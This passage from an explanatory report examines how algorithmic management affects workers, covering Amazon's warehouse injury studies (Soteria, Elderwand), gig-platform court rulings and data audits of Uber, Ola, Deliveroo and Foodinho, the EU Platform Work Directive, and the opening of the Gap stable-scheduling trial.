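Warehouse size may still affect the comparison. If Amazon's large warehouses had the company's overall rate of 6.54, other companies' large warehouses would need an implausibly low rate of about 0.8 to bring the average down to 5.4. Either Amazon's large sites are safer than its small ones, or the two government datasets don't match well. The size of Amazon's excess is therefore uncertain, but its rate was higher than the average in both comparisons.

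Amazon's main reply is that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen as its deliveries got faster. Instead, its recordable injury rate fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023, and the rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least a day of work fell by 75%. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. But if that is right, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast people work, and the trend can't show that a fast pace is harmless. Starting in 2019 also makes the improvement look larger, because the recordable rate was 24% higher that year than in 2017. Measured from 2017, it fell by about 10%.

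Amazon adds that its delivery operations recorded 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, below the courier average of 9.7. That is a good result, but it is for delivery rather than warehousing.

Reporting habits could distort all these figures. Many Amazon warehouses have a first-aid clinic, and an injury that needs only first aid usually isn't recorded. Dozens of workers told the committee's staff that clinics had delayed sending them to a doctor. Amazon denies hiding injuries and says an OSHA investigation of its records found only small clerical errors. In December 2024, O'Donovan and Gurley reported in *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* that federal prosecutors in New York were also investigating the allegation.

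Some harm would go unrecorded even if every clinic followed the rules. *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) surveyed Amazon's warehouse workers and found much higher injury rates than OSHA's data show. More than two-thirds of those surveyed had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion, according to *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023). A worker who rests a sore back at home without reporting it doesn't appear in the official rate. This happens at other companies too, and if they record a smaller share of their injuries than Amazon does, comparing official rates makes Amazon look worse than it is.

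Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026) reports the newest national figures, which are for 2025. They are encouraging, but they cover all private employers, so they don't show whether Amazon's warehouses have become safer relative to others.

### Project Soteria

Injury rates don't explain why people get hurt, but Amazon investigated the causes itself. In the first months of the pandemic, its total injury rate fell 40% below the 2019 level. The company had stopped monitoring individual work rates in early March 2020, paused write-ups for slowness two weeks later, and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until the start of May. It set up Project Soteria to find out which changes had reduced injuries. The team analysed 42 variables, including order volume, staffing and the weight people lifted, using data on about 423,000 employees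 over 28 weeks.

Soteria found that injuries rose with the work rate and that pausing discipline for slow work had helped reduce them. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were the cause. It also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

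The team asked to keep the pause on disciplining workers over their speed while it continued its research, and apparently also to test more generous time off at a few sites. Senior managers turned down both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, the managers wanted more detailed proposals that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery.

The team then looked for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. Output was the objective and injury was a constraint, so if the threshold equals the existing injury rate, a plan can satisfy it without preventing any injuries. The team calculated that the picking rate could rise from 282 items an hour to 341 with no more injuries than before, but Amazon would have had to fill every position and increase unpaid time off more than sixfold. The solution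 also included many more write-ups, which the same report had linked to injuries. The committee's staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted it.

Managers seem to have accepted one of Soteria's proposals for a time, which was to discipline the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon used the 3% figure when it resumed speed discipline in October 2020, and later went back to 5%. The summary at the front of the Senate report, however, says managers made no policy changes.

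In 2021 the Soteria team tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State. Pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, joints, tendons and nerves. The average picking rate fell from 300 to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. A trial at one warehouse over about three months is weak evidence, but it suggests that safety and output don't always conflict. Amazon's safety report for 2022 describes an automated rotation program at selected buildings that moves people between jobs using different muscles. The company didn't tell the committee whether this program came from the trial.

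Soteria's last known proposal was to have the software wait 10 to 15 seconds before sending each new container. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI said Soteria's methods were flawed and found that people who worked faster had fewer injuries. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might be "frail", meaning more likely to get hurt in any job, and recommended against the delay. Amazon cancelled the trial of the delay and tested more frequent safety meetings for new employees instead.

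Core AI's result doesn't show that working faster is safe. Suppose sturdy workers suffer 2 injuries per 100 people at a slow pace and 3 at a fast pace, while frail workers suffer 6 and 9. If the sturdy workers work fast and the frail ones work slowly, the fast group has half the injury rate of the slow group (3 versus 6), even though both kinds of worker are safer at the slow pace. Core AI also acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time, so some people may have been slow because they were already hurt. And it had no data on the pace managers expected, which may matter more than the pace workers achieved.

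Soteria's evidence has weaknesses too. The pandemic changed many things about warehouse work at once, and an economist from Core AI testified that Soteria hadn't controlled properly for other causes. A worker with a bad back may slow down, be written up and only then report the injury, which would make discipline look more harmful than it is. Time off may also reduce reports more than injuries, because people can rest at home instead of visiting the clinic.

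Amazon calls Soteria outdated and "analytically unsound", and says it never used the work. Amazon may be right about the analysis, but it made its 2020 decisions two years before Core AI's review, so that criticism can't explain them. The reason given in the surviving record is productivity. A third internal study, from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at one type of robotic warehouse but little or none in several other parts of the business.

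### Project Elderwand

Around 2021 a second project, Elderwand, examined how many picks workers could make before the repeated movement put too much strain on their lower backs. It put the limit at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker made 2,398, and some sites exceeded 3,000.

Elderwand found that risk rises gradually, by 0.7% to 0.9% for every 100 extra items. The figure of 1,940, which news reports often describe as the point where risk begins to rise, was actually the top of a range that began at 1,690. The project's prediction that the limit would lower the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1% is also doubtful. That is exactly the percentage reduction in movements from 2,398 to 1,940, so the project seems to have assumed that risk falls in direct proportion to movements. If the 0.7% to 0.9% figure describes relative risk, the same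 reduction would prevent only about 3% to 4% of injuries.

Elderwand proposed to enforce the limit with an existing program that offered workers 30-second breaks. The new version would stop giving tasks to anyone working too fast until they had rested. The team warned that this could have a "huge operational impact" and recommended a small preliminary trial to measure disruption to the business. The team said the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries.

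Amazon says the pilot showed that "the intervention was ineffective". In a Washington State case, an Amazon witness testified more specifically that the software sampled people's work in a way that couldn't enforce the limit. The pilot may therefore have shown that the tool didn't slow people down, but it couldn't have shown whether slowing them down would protect their backs.

Amazon didn't adopt the limit, though lowering its expected rates was another option. It kept the original 30-second breaks, despite an internal finding that they hadn't reduced recorded musculoskeletal injuries. Pickers whom the committee's staff interviewed in 2023 were expected to pick 350 to 450 items an hour, well above Elderwand's 216.

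### Robots and the type of injury

The best independent evidence is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), which compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. It covered more than 140 US sites from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

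George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) distinguishes severe injuries, such as broken bones, which cause people to miss work, from non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties but no missed work. With those percentages, robotic sites have more injuries overall unless severe injuries at the traditional sites are nearly twice as common as non-severe ones.

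Burtch and colleagues attribute the increase in non-severe injuries to robots taking over the heavy lifting and long walks, which leaves people with faster and more repetitive work. These injuries rose especially sharply in busy periods such as the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported picking targets two to three times as high. The researchers conclude that the faster pace accounts for at least part of the increase.

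Earlier counts had suggested that robots made serious injuries more common. OnLabor cites a report that the serious injury rate at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019 was more than 54% higher than at its other sites. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) describes a similar result from leaked internal records. Much of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "serious". The 2022 figures that Sanders quotes from a labor organization include workers who moved to modified duty as well as those who missed work. If the earlier counts did the same, they included many injuries that Burtch and colleagues would call non-severe.

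Their severity categories also depend on how a warehouse handles injured workers. A sprained wrist counts as non-severe if the warehouse offers the worker light duties, but severe if it sends the worker home. Robotic sites might therefore appear to have fewer severe injuries partly because they have more light work to offer, though that wouldn't easily explain a rise in total injuries.

### Separating software from targets and staffing

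None of these studies isolates the effect of software. Robotic warehouses differ from traditional ones in their equipment, layout and targets, and Amazon didn't choose at random which sites would get robots, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all these differences. Part of that effect probably comes from automation itself, because workers whose next container is already waiting lose the short pauses and varied muscle use that come with walking between shelves.

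Soteria's evidence points more towards management policy. In spring 2020 Amazon relaxed monitoring and discipline, and injuries fell, though there is no sign that it had replaced the software that assigned the work. The recorded injury rate rose again in 2021, after Amazon had resumed disciplining workers for working too slowly. Pressure to work fast could explain both changes, but so could other pandemic measures that made warehouses temporarily safer.

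Staffing is hard to separate from pace, because each worker has more to do when a site is short of people. Soteria's calculation for picking assumed a staffing increase of about a quarter. High turnover also complicates comparisons, since a site with many new employees may have more injuries at any pace.

The cancelled trial of slower containers could have answered much of the question. Amazon could have added the delay at randomly chosen workstations within one building, where the staff, equipment and clinic would have been the same. A fall in injuries at those stations would have been good evidence that the software's pacing mattered. Amazon could also have varied the expected rate at other stations to test the target's effect separately.

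On the available evidence, speed targets and the penalties for missing them are more likely to have caused harm than errors in how the software assigns work. The software still matters because it lets a company time every scan and rank hundreds of thousands of people each week, and so enforce targets more consistently than a supervisor with a stopwatch could.

### Injuries that continue while the system works

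Southwest's crew software did harm when it failed, and the airline lost more than a billion dollars. But warehouse workers can get hurt while the software does what managers want, and the company benefits from the speed. If pickers went from 2,398 items a shift to Elderwand's limit of 1,940, Amazon would need about 24% more picking hours to handle the same volume.

Injuries also cost Amazon money, for instance through compensation and lost working time, so it has some reason to prevent them. But workers bear the pain and may lose income, and the fines are small, with OSHA proposing less than $300,000 in total for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years. As in the earlier example of a harmful proxy, an employer that bears only part of the harm from injuries will prefer a faster pace than is best overall.

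The harm in warehouses is also easier to overlook. Thousands of stranded passengers made Southwest's problem obvious within days, whereas back injuries happen one at a time and may develop over months. Amazon's own analysts disagreed about the cause after studying data on hundreds of thousands of people. Southwest had a fix ready for its crew software about six weeks after it resumed a full schedule, while Amazon was still disciplining its slowest workers four years after Soteria recommended continuing the pause.

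Washington State issued four citations to Amazon in 2021 and 2022 over unsafe work at its warehouses. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw them out in July 2024, finding that the state hadn't proved the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon won again on appeal that year, and the state said it would appeal further. The ruling deserves more than a footnote in the Senate report because the judge heard evidence from both sides about Soteria, though it doesn't establish that the pace was safe. More recently, Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how workers at a New York warehouse secured a state investigation, which is not yet a finding against the company.

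By December 2024, four states had laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers about any quota and the penalties for missing it. California fined Amazon $5.9 million under its quota law in June 2024. The Warehouse Worker Protection Act, a federal bill that the committee's staff supported, would also require employers to explain how they set and monitor quotas. It would ban any quota that kept people from following safety rules or using the toilet, and would order OSHA to write a standard for preventing musculoskeletal disorders.

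Disclosure lets workers challenge targets they otherwise wouldn't know, but it doesn't by itself slow the pace of work. The proposed ban would work more like a constraint in an optimizer, because an employer couldn't trade it away for higher output. But as the staff describe it, the bill sets no maximum rate, so a regulator might still have to prove that a particular pace was unsafe, which Washington State failed to do.

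## Court rulings and data audits on app-based drivers and couriers

Drivers and couriers who work through an app may never deal with a manager, because the app offers them jobs, shows them the pay and can lock them out. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the European Union at about 43 million. Much of what outsiders know about how these systems treat workers comes from lawsuits, regulators' investigations and workers who asked for their own data.

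### What the app decides and what the worker sees

Matching workers with jobs is the step that most clearly involves an optimizer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary describes a Dutch court case that partly concerned Uber's "batched matching" system. Such a system collects requests for a short time and assigns them together, instead of immediately giving each passenger the nearest free driver.

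Suppose driver A is 2 minutes from passenger 1 and 3 minutes from passenger 2, while driver B is 3 minutes from passenger 1 and 9 minutes from passenger 2. If passenger 1 asks first and gets the nearest driver, A takes passenger 1, B takes passenger 2, and the two pickups take a total of 11 minutes. Swapping the drivers cuts the total to 6. But driver A sees only that the app didn't assign them the passenger 2 minutes away, and can't tell whether that was a good assignment, a mistake or a punishment.

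Drivers' pay can be set without an optimizer. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber's British drivers used to earn an amount based on the time and distance of each trip, after Uber took a fixed commission of 20% and later 25%. Uber announced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023, and the rest of the country followed by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors Uber doesn't disclose. Uber's chief executive told investors that the aim was to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

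An Uber driver sees the pay for a trip before accepting it, but not what the passenger pays, and Uber forbids drivers from asking. Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing each driver the average share of fares it had kept over the week.

Platforms also score workers. Passengers rate Uber's drivers, and a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, concerned a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver, according to WageIndicator. Such scores are a form of algorithmic management even when no software searches for a best plan. A low score may lead to fewer or worse jobs, and a suspicion of fraud may lead the company to deactivate, or close, the worker's account.

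### Deliveroo's booking ranking

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's Italian couriers could reserve shifts through a weekly booking system that gave some of them first choice. Three local unions challenged it in December 2019. According to their description, recorded in the labour court's order (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021), couriers learned through the app each Sunday when they could start booking on Monday. Those with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next group from 15:00 and the rest from 17:00, when fewer shifts remained.

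The statistics measured "reliability" and "participation". Couriers lost points if they did not log on in the delivery zone within 15 minutes of the start of a booked session. The unions said cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice also lowered the score. The system applied the same penalty to a courier who overslept, fell ill, looked after a sick child or went on strike.

A low reliability score could lead to an even lower one. Suppose reliability is the share of booked sessions that a courier attends. A courier who misses one session out of ten scores 90%. If that score means a later booking time, and the courier can then book only four sessions, missing one of them lowers the score to 75%.

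Deliveroo replied that booking was optional, since couriers could log on and receive orders without it. It also said that couriers could cancel a session until it began without affecting their statistics, and that nothing in the system penalised people for not working. It added that Frank, its assignment algorithm, had no connection with the statistics. Some accounts nevertheless blame Frank, including IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, whose full title calls Frank discriminatory. If Deliveroo was right about Frank, the harm came from a score and three opening times, not from the optimizer that assigned orders.

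Deliveroo dropped the ranking on 2 November 2020 and asked the judge to end the case. She refused because the unions also wanted damages and a declaration that the system had been discriminatory. At the end of December the court ruled in the unions' favour. It found the ranking "blind" to the reasons for an absence and awarded them €50,000, mind (2021) reported. The court also told Deliveroo to publicise the decision and change its algorithm to avoid discrimination, according to IOE's *Italy*, an industrial relations bulletin.

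Deliveroo had removed the ranking by then, about ten and a half months after the unions sued. It never conceded their claims, so it is unclear whether the lawsuit was the reason. The €50,000 doesn't show what couriers lost, because the unions had asked for compensation for non-financial harm to themselves. The case established that the rule was unfair to people with good reasons for missing work, but not how many shifts they lost because of it.

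### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. It also restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and requires companies that rely on such decisions to give meaningful information about the logic involved. Drivers used these rights against Uber and Ola in the Netherlands, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers.

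In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in three linked judgments.

One judgment concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, citing fraud. They had no personal contact with the company over the decision and lost significant income, according to WageIndicator. Uber argued that the decisions weren't fully automated because its staff had reviewed the software's findings, and the lower court accepted this. The appeal court, however, found that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

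Although people were involved in the process, Uber had in effect left the decision to its software. The court also treated ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions.

The court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information drivers needed to understand a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in the database of an EU agency that studies working conditions. The drivers had sued for information, and winning meant that Uber had to tell them enough to argue their case. It didn't prove that they were innocent of fraud, and Uber may have been right about some of them.

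In October 2023 the court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that daily rate, the penalty covers 146 days of delay.

### Foodinho's repeated violations

Foodinho, the Italian company behind the Glovo delivery app, had a similar dispute with Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which fined it €2.6 million in 2021. According to Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023), the company hadn't properly told couriers how its system worked and lacked safeguards to ensure that the software rated them accurately and fairly. JD Supra notes that it had also given couriers no way to challenge the algorithm's decisions.

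These findings show that Foodinho had no adequate way to find out whether the ratings were wrong, and that a courier with a wrong rating had no reliable way to get it corrected. They leave open whether the ratings were accurate.

The Garante opened a second investigation into Foodinho after news that a courier had died during a delivery, QuotidianoPiù (2024) reported. The decision, Garante Privacy (2024), records inspections in December 2022 and early 2023, and another in July 2023 after a complaint about the couriers' app. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The problems included standardised messages that Foodinho sent to couriers whose accounts it had blocked or deactivated, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

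The second fine came to about €140 per courier. Foodinho then asked for more time, arguing that the required changes were technically complex. The Garante extended the main deadline from 60 days to 150, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Foodinho was still working on compliance more than three years after the first fine, whereas Southwest had a fix for its crew software within weeks. An airline loses money every day its crew scheduling fails, while a platform loses very little by deactivating a courier without explanation.

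The Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million over a lack of transparency in the algorithms that managed about 8,000 couriers, and over the company's use of their location data, according to IAPP's *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy*.

### An audit of Uber's pay in Britain

Court cases show what a company did to particular workers, but not what happened to pay across thousands of trips. To study pay at that scale, Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed Uber's own records of more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Worker Info Exchange had requested the records, which covered 258 British drivers, under data protection law.

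Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver. The files shared no trip identifier, so the researchers matched fares to payments by timestamp. They also met 15 drivers to decide what to measure.

Hourly pay depends heavily on which hours count. Uber counts the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger or carrying one. A British employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and ready for work, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Binns and colleagues calculated both versions for the years before and after dynamic pricing, adjusted for inflation but not for fuel, insurance or other costs:

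| Hours counted | Pay per hour, year before | Pay per hour, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows together imply that the share of available time drivers spent on jobs fell from about 60% to about 53%. If pay on the job had stayed the same, drivers would have earned about £19.64 per available hour. Roughly four-fifths of the drop in hourly pay therefore came from extra waiting, and the rest from lower pay while working.

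Of 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger drop than among all the drivers, but the drop for all the drivers in the table is 14%. The discrepancy may be because the researchers adjusted only the all-driver figures for inflation.

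### Uber's share of the fare

An Uber spokesman had already responded to press reports that the company sometimes kept almost half of a fare, saying that this wasn't the case when averaged over a week and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The audit partly supports him. Uber's average share per trip was still 25% after dynamic pricing was introduced, but its median share across drivers rose from 25% to 29%. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger paid on others.

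Uber tended to keep a higher percentage of expensive fares, so a stable average percentage per trip can hide a larger share of total fares. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average is 25%, but it receives £17 of the £50 total, or 34%.

Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber kept per hour of a driver's trips, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Dynamic pricing probably explains only part of this. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes 2020, when Uber's commission was still 20% in the drivers' records. The study also doesn't describe the amounts as adjusted for inflation, and British prices rose sharply between the two periods.

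Uber also calculates its share differently, by subtracting passenger discounts and certain fees. If the full price of a trip is £20, and the driver gets £14 and the passenger a £4 discount, the researchers count £6 as Uber's share, although Uber keeps £2. They argue that the full price is what Uber thinks the trip is worth. Using it may be reasonable for judging how well Uber pays drivers, but it overstates how much money Uber receives.

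### Whether pay became unpredictable

Drivers complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on trips from one year and used them to predict pay in another, giving the models more than 60 facts about each trip. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

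Trips from 2021 predicted 2022 pay well (a score of 0.84), but trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay extremely badly (−54). Trips from 2023 predicted 2024 pay well again (0.89). Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' old knowledge much less useful, although drivers might gradually learn the new pattern.

The evidence that pay fell is stronger than the evidence that it became unpredictable. In the full results, a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. If dynamic pricing had made old patterns useless, these models should have failed too. The −54 may partly reflect an apparent change in how Uber recorded some fares and charges in February 2022.

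The sample may also be unrepresentative. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and those who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more problems than most. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

*FairFare* (2025) used a similar approach in the United States, with 45 drivers and 76,625 rides. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips. Base pay was 55% of the passenger's charge, though the rest includes fees as well as the company's share. Binns and colleagues say the project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it.

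### Flexible hours and unpaid waiting

App work has advantages for many people, who can usually log on when they like, turn down a job or stop for the day without asking anyone. Research that Binns and colleagues review found that many drivers accept the idea that they are entrepreneurs, and that couriers for Wolt, another delivery app, considered its management less harsh than Uber's. The review also cites British surveys in which platform workers strongly supported more labour rights, so workers can like the flexibility without being satisfied with everything else.

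Flexible hours are also linked to the waiting, because if anyone can log on at any time, the number of drivers can easily exceed the number of jobs. Suppose 100 drivers spend 60% of their time on jobs. If 13 more join and demand stays the same, that share falls to 53%, the drop the audit implies. Drivers at the researchers' workshop blamed a recruitment drive, and one put the number of new drivers at 10,000.

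Extra drivers shorten passengers' waits and cost Uber very little, because it doesn't pay drivers for waiting time. An objective that counts passengers' waits but not drivers' would favour having too many drivers, however fares were set. Some of the lost income may therefore come from decisions about recruitment and unpaid time rather than from the pricing software. One driver suggested that Uber could advise people when to work, which would cause drivers little loss of flexibility if they could ignore the advice.

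### Delivery deadlines and road accidents

A delivery deadline can make a scheduling error physically dangerous for couriers. If an app allows 15 minutes for a 3-kilometre ride, the courier must average 12 km/h. If the restaurant hands over the food 5 minutes late and the deadline stays the same, the courier must average 18 km/h, including time stopped at traffic lights. A crash at 18 km/h involves more than twice as much energy as one at 12 km/h.

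Deadlines that depend on past delivery times could also tighten by themselves. If couriers beat a 30-minute limit by 10% and the platform uses their times to set the next limit, that limit will be 27 minutes. If they beat it by 10% again, the following one will be just over 24 minutes. A warehouse that bases its targets on the team's recent results has the same problem.

The legal cases don't show how often this happens or how many crashes it causes. A death led to the second Foodinho inquiry, but the Garante was investigating how the company used personal data, so the death isn't evidence about deadlines. The Uber audit measured pay and waiting time, not safety.

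In July 2021, Chinese regulators told food-delivery platforms to relax delivery times and to stop using the "strictest algorithm" as the standard for couriers. Platforms have since changed their timing rules. A fall in accidents after such a change wouldn't show that it worked, because the number of couriers, the types of vehicle and police enforcement may also change. A better test would allow longer delivery times in some cities before others and compare crashes per kilometre.

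Longer delivery deadlines might also help less than people hope. They remove the penalty for arriving late, but couriers paid per delivery can still earn more by finishing early. At €4 per delivery, a courier makes €12 an hour by completing three deliveries and €16 by completing four. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, this incentive is likely to make couriers ride less carefully.

### How opacity keeps errors going

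Mistakes are likely to last longer in an opaque system than in a transparent one, even if they are no more common. To get a mistake corrected, the affected worker has to notice it, find evidence, and get that evidence to a person who can change the result. Withholding information makes each step harder.

A driver who gets 75% of a £20 fare earns £15. If the share drops to 60%, the driver earns £12, but with the fare hidden, the driver can't tell this from a £16 trip at the old rate. Showing that the share fell takes many drivers' records, which is why Binns and colleagues needed a two-year project and a non-profit with legal support.

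Workers may also obey rules that don't exist. Some drivers at the workshop suspected that Uber sent them fewer jobs after they turned trips down, and one described accepting unsuitable trips as a result. The audit didn't establish whether Uber penalises refusals, but drivers who believe it does will behave much as they would under a real penalty, without a confirmed penalty to appeal against.

Individual explanations matter in automated fraud detection because even an accurate program can flag many innocent drivers. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 drivers commit fraud, and a program catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest drivers. It flags 950 guilty drivers and 990 innocent ones, so more than half of the drivers it flags are innocent, even though it classifies about 99% of all drivers correctly. An innocent driver who knows which trips looked suspicious may be able to explain them, but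 a standard message about a breach of terms doesn't identify those trips. The company may then take the lack of successful appeals as a sign that the program works.

Some automated decisions are hard to explain for technical reasons. A fraud score may combine so many signals that even the engineers can't easily say why one driver scored higher than another. With batched matching, a complete explanation of one driver's assignment would have to include where other drivers and passengers were at the time.

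Much of the opacity in these cases arose because companies chose not to share information they already had, not because their software was too complex to interpret. Uber knows what each passenger paid and used to include this in drivers' weekly reports. Deliveroo could have told couriers exactly how an absence changed their score. A useful test for such withholding is whether the company could answer the worker's question if a court ordered it to.

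Companies can have good reasons for some secrecy, since publishing every rule for detecting fraud would help people commit it. This justifies omitting certain details, but not sending everyone the same message. Disclosure can also fail to help when people can't use the data in the form provided, as with Uber's dozens of separate files.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is meant to address many of these problems. It covers automated systems that monitor workers or help make significant decisions about them, including decisions about the price of an individual job. Its duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act.

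| Problem in the cases | What the Directive requires |
|---|---|
| Workers don't know how a score or assignment works | Platforms must disclose the main factors, their relative importance and how a worker's behaviour affects the result |
| Human review is only symbolic | Reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and a person must make any decision to close an account |
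| A deactivated worker gets a standard message | The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks |
| The company holds the evidence | Courts must be able to order disclosure, even of confidential information |

Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action. Those that break the rules on data and automated decisions can be fined up to the GDPR's upper limit.

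The Directive also makes it easier for workers to claim employment rights. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

The Directive bans platforms from using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health, and it requires platforms to assess the risk of accidents. But these rules protect only people who have, or are deemed to have, an employment relationship. A genuinely self-employed courier can demand an explanation for a deactivation, but these rules don't protect them from a dangerous deadline. The Directive also sets no minimum delivery time, so even employees may have to argue about what counts as undue pressure.

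It also does not expressly require a platform to show drivers what each passenger paid. A driver could ask for an explanation of the pay for a trip, and national courts may have to decide whether the explanation must include the fare.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted all of these except Lithuania. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive.

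The European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws in the process (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). Until the remaining 23 countries finish adopting the rules, most of their drivers and couriers will have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law, which took the Amsterdam drivers years to use.

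## Experiments that changed the scheduling rules for shifts and appointments

Laws such as the Platform Work Directive are based on the assumption that different rules would do less harm. Researchers have tested this assumption in shops, restaurants and a clinic, either by studying a change in the scheduling rules or by calculating the effects a different rule would have had.

### How shops schedule at short notice

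Many shops use just-in-time scheduling, which aims to have just enough staff for the customers they expect. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. A company's finance department forecasts a store's sales or traffic from the same week of the previous year, adjusting for business trends and the weather. An algorithm converts the forecast into hours of labour. The software gives those hours to full-time workers first and divides the rest among part-timers according to their stated availability. If plans change, managers add shifts, cut them or send people home early. Some shops also use on-call shifts, for which workers must keep the time free even though the shop may cancel a few hours beforehand.

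A small change in trade can cause a large change in part-timers' pay. Suppose a shop normally needs 300 hours of work a week, 200 from full-timers and 100 from part-timers. If forecast trade drops by 10%, the shop needs 30 fewer hours. All 30 come from the part-timers, who together lose 30% of their income that week.

In a national survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 87% of retail employees aged 26 to 32 said their weekly hours varied, by an average of 48% of their usual hours. *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) found that 56% of fathers and 39% of mothers at the clothing chain Gap had cancelled something important to their child within three months because of their work schedule. Nearly half of Gap's workers said their schedule interfered with their sleep. But people in these jobs also have low pay and few hours, so a survey alone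 can't show how much the schedule contributes to their problems.

### The Gap trial

To find out, the same researchers ran a randomized trial with Gap from November 2015 to August 2016. It covered 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago, 19 of which changed their scheduling while 9 served as controls. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random. The other three had helped develop the changes and stayed in the treatment group.

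Managers in the treatment stores used fewer start and end times, made each worker's shifts more consistent from week to week, and offered some part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours. Workers could swap shifts through an app. Thirteen stores also received extra staff for periods when their sales and traffic data suggested they were understaffed.

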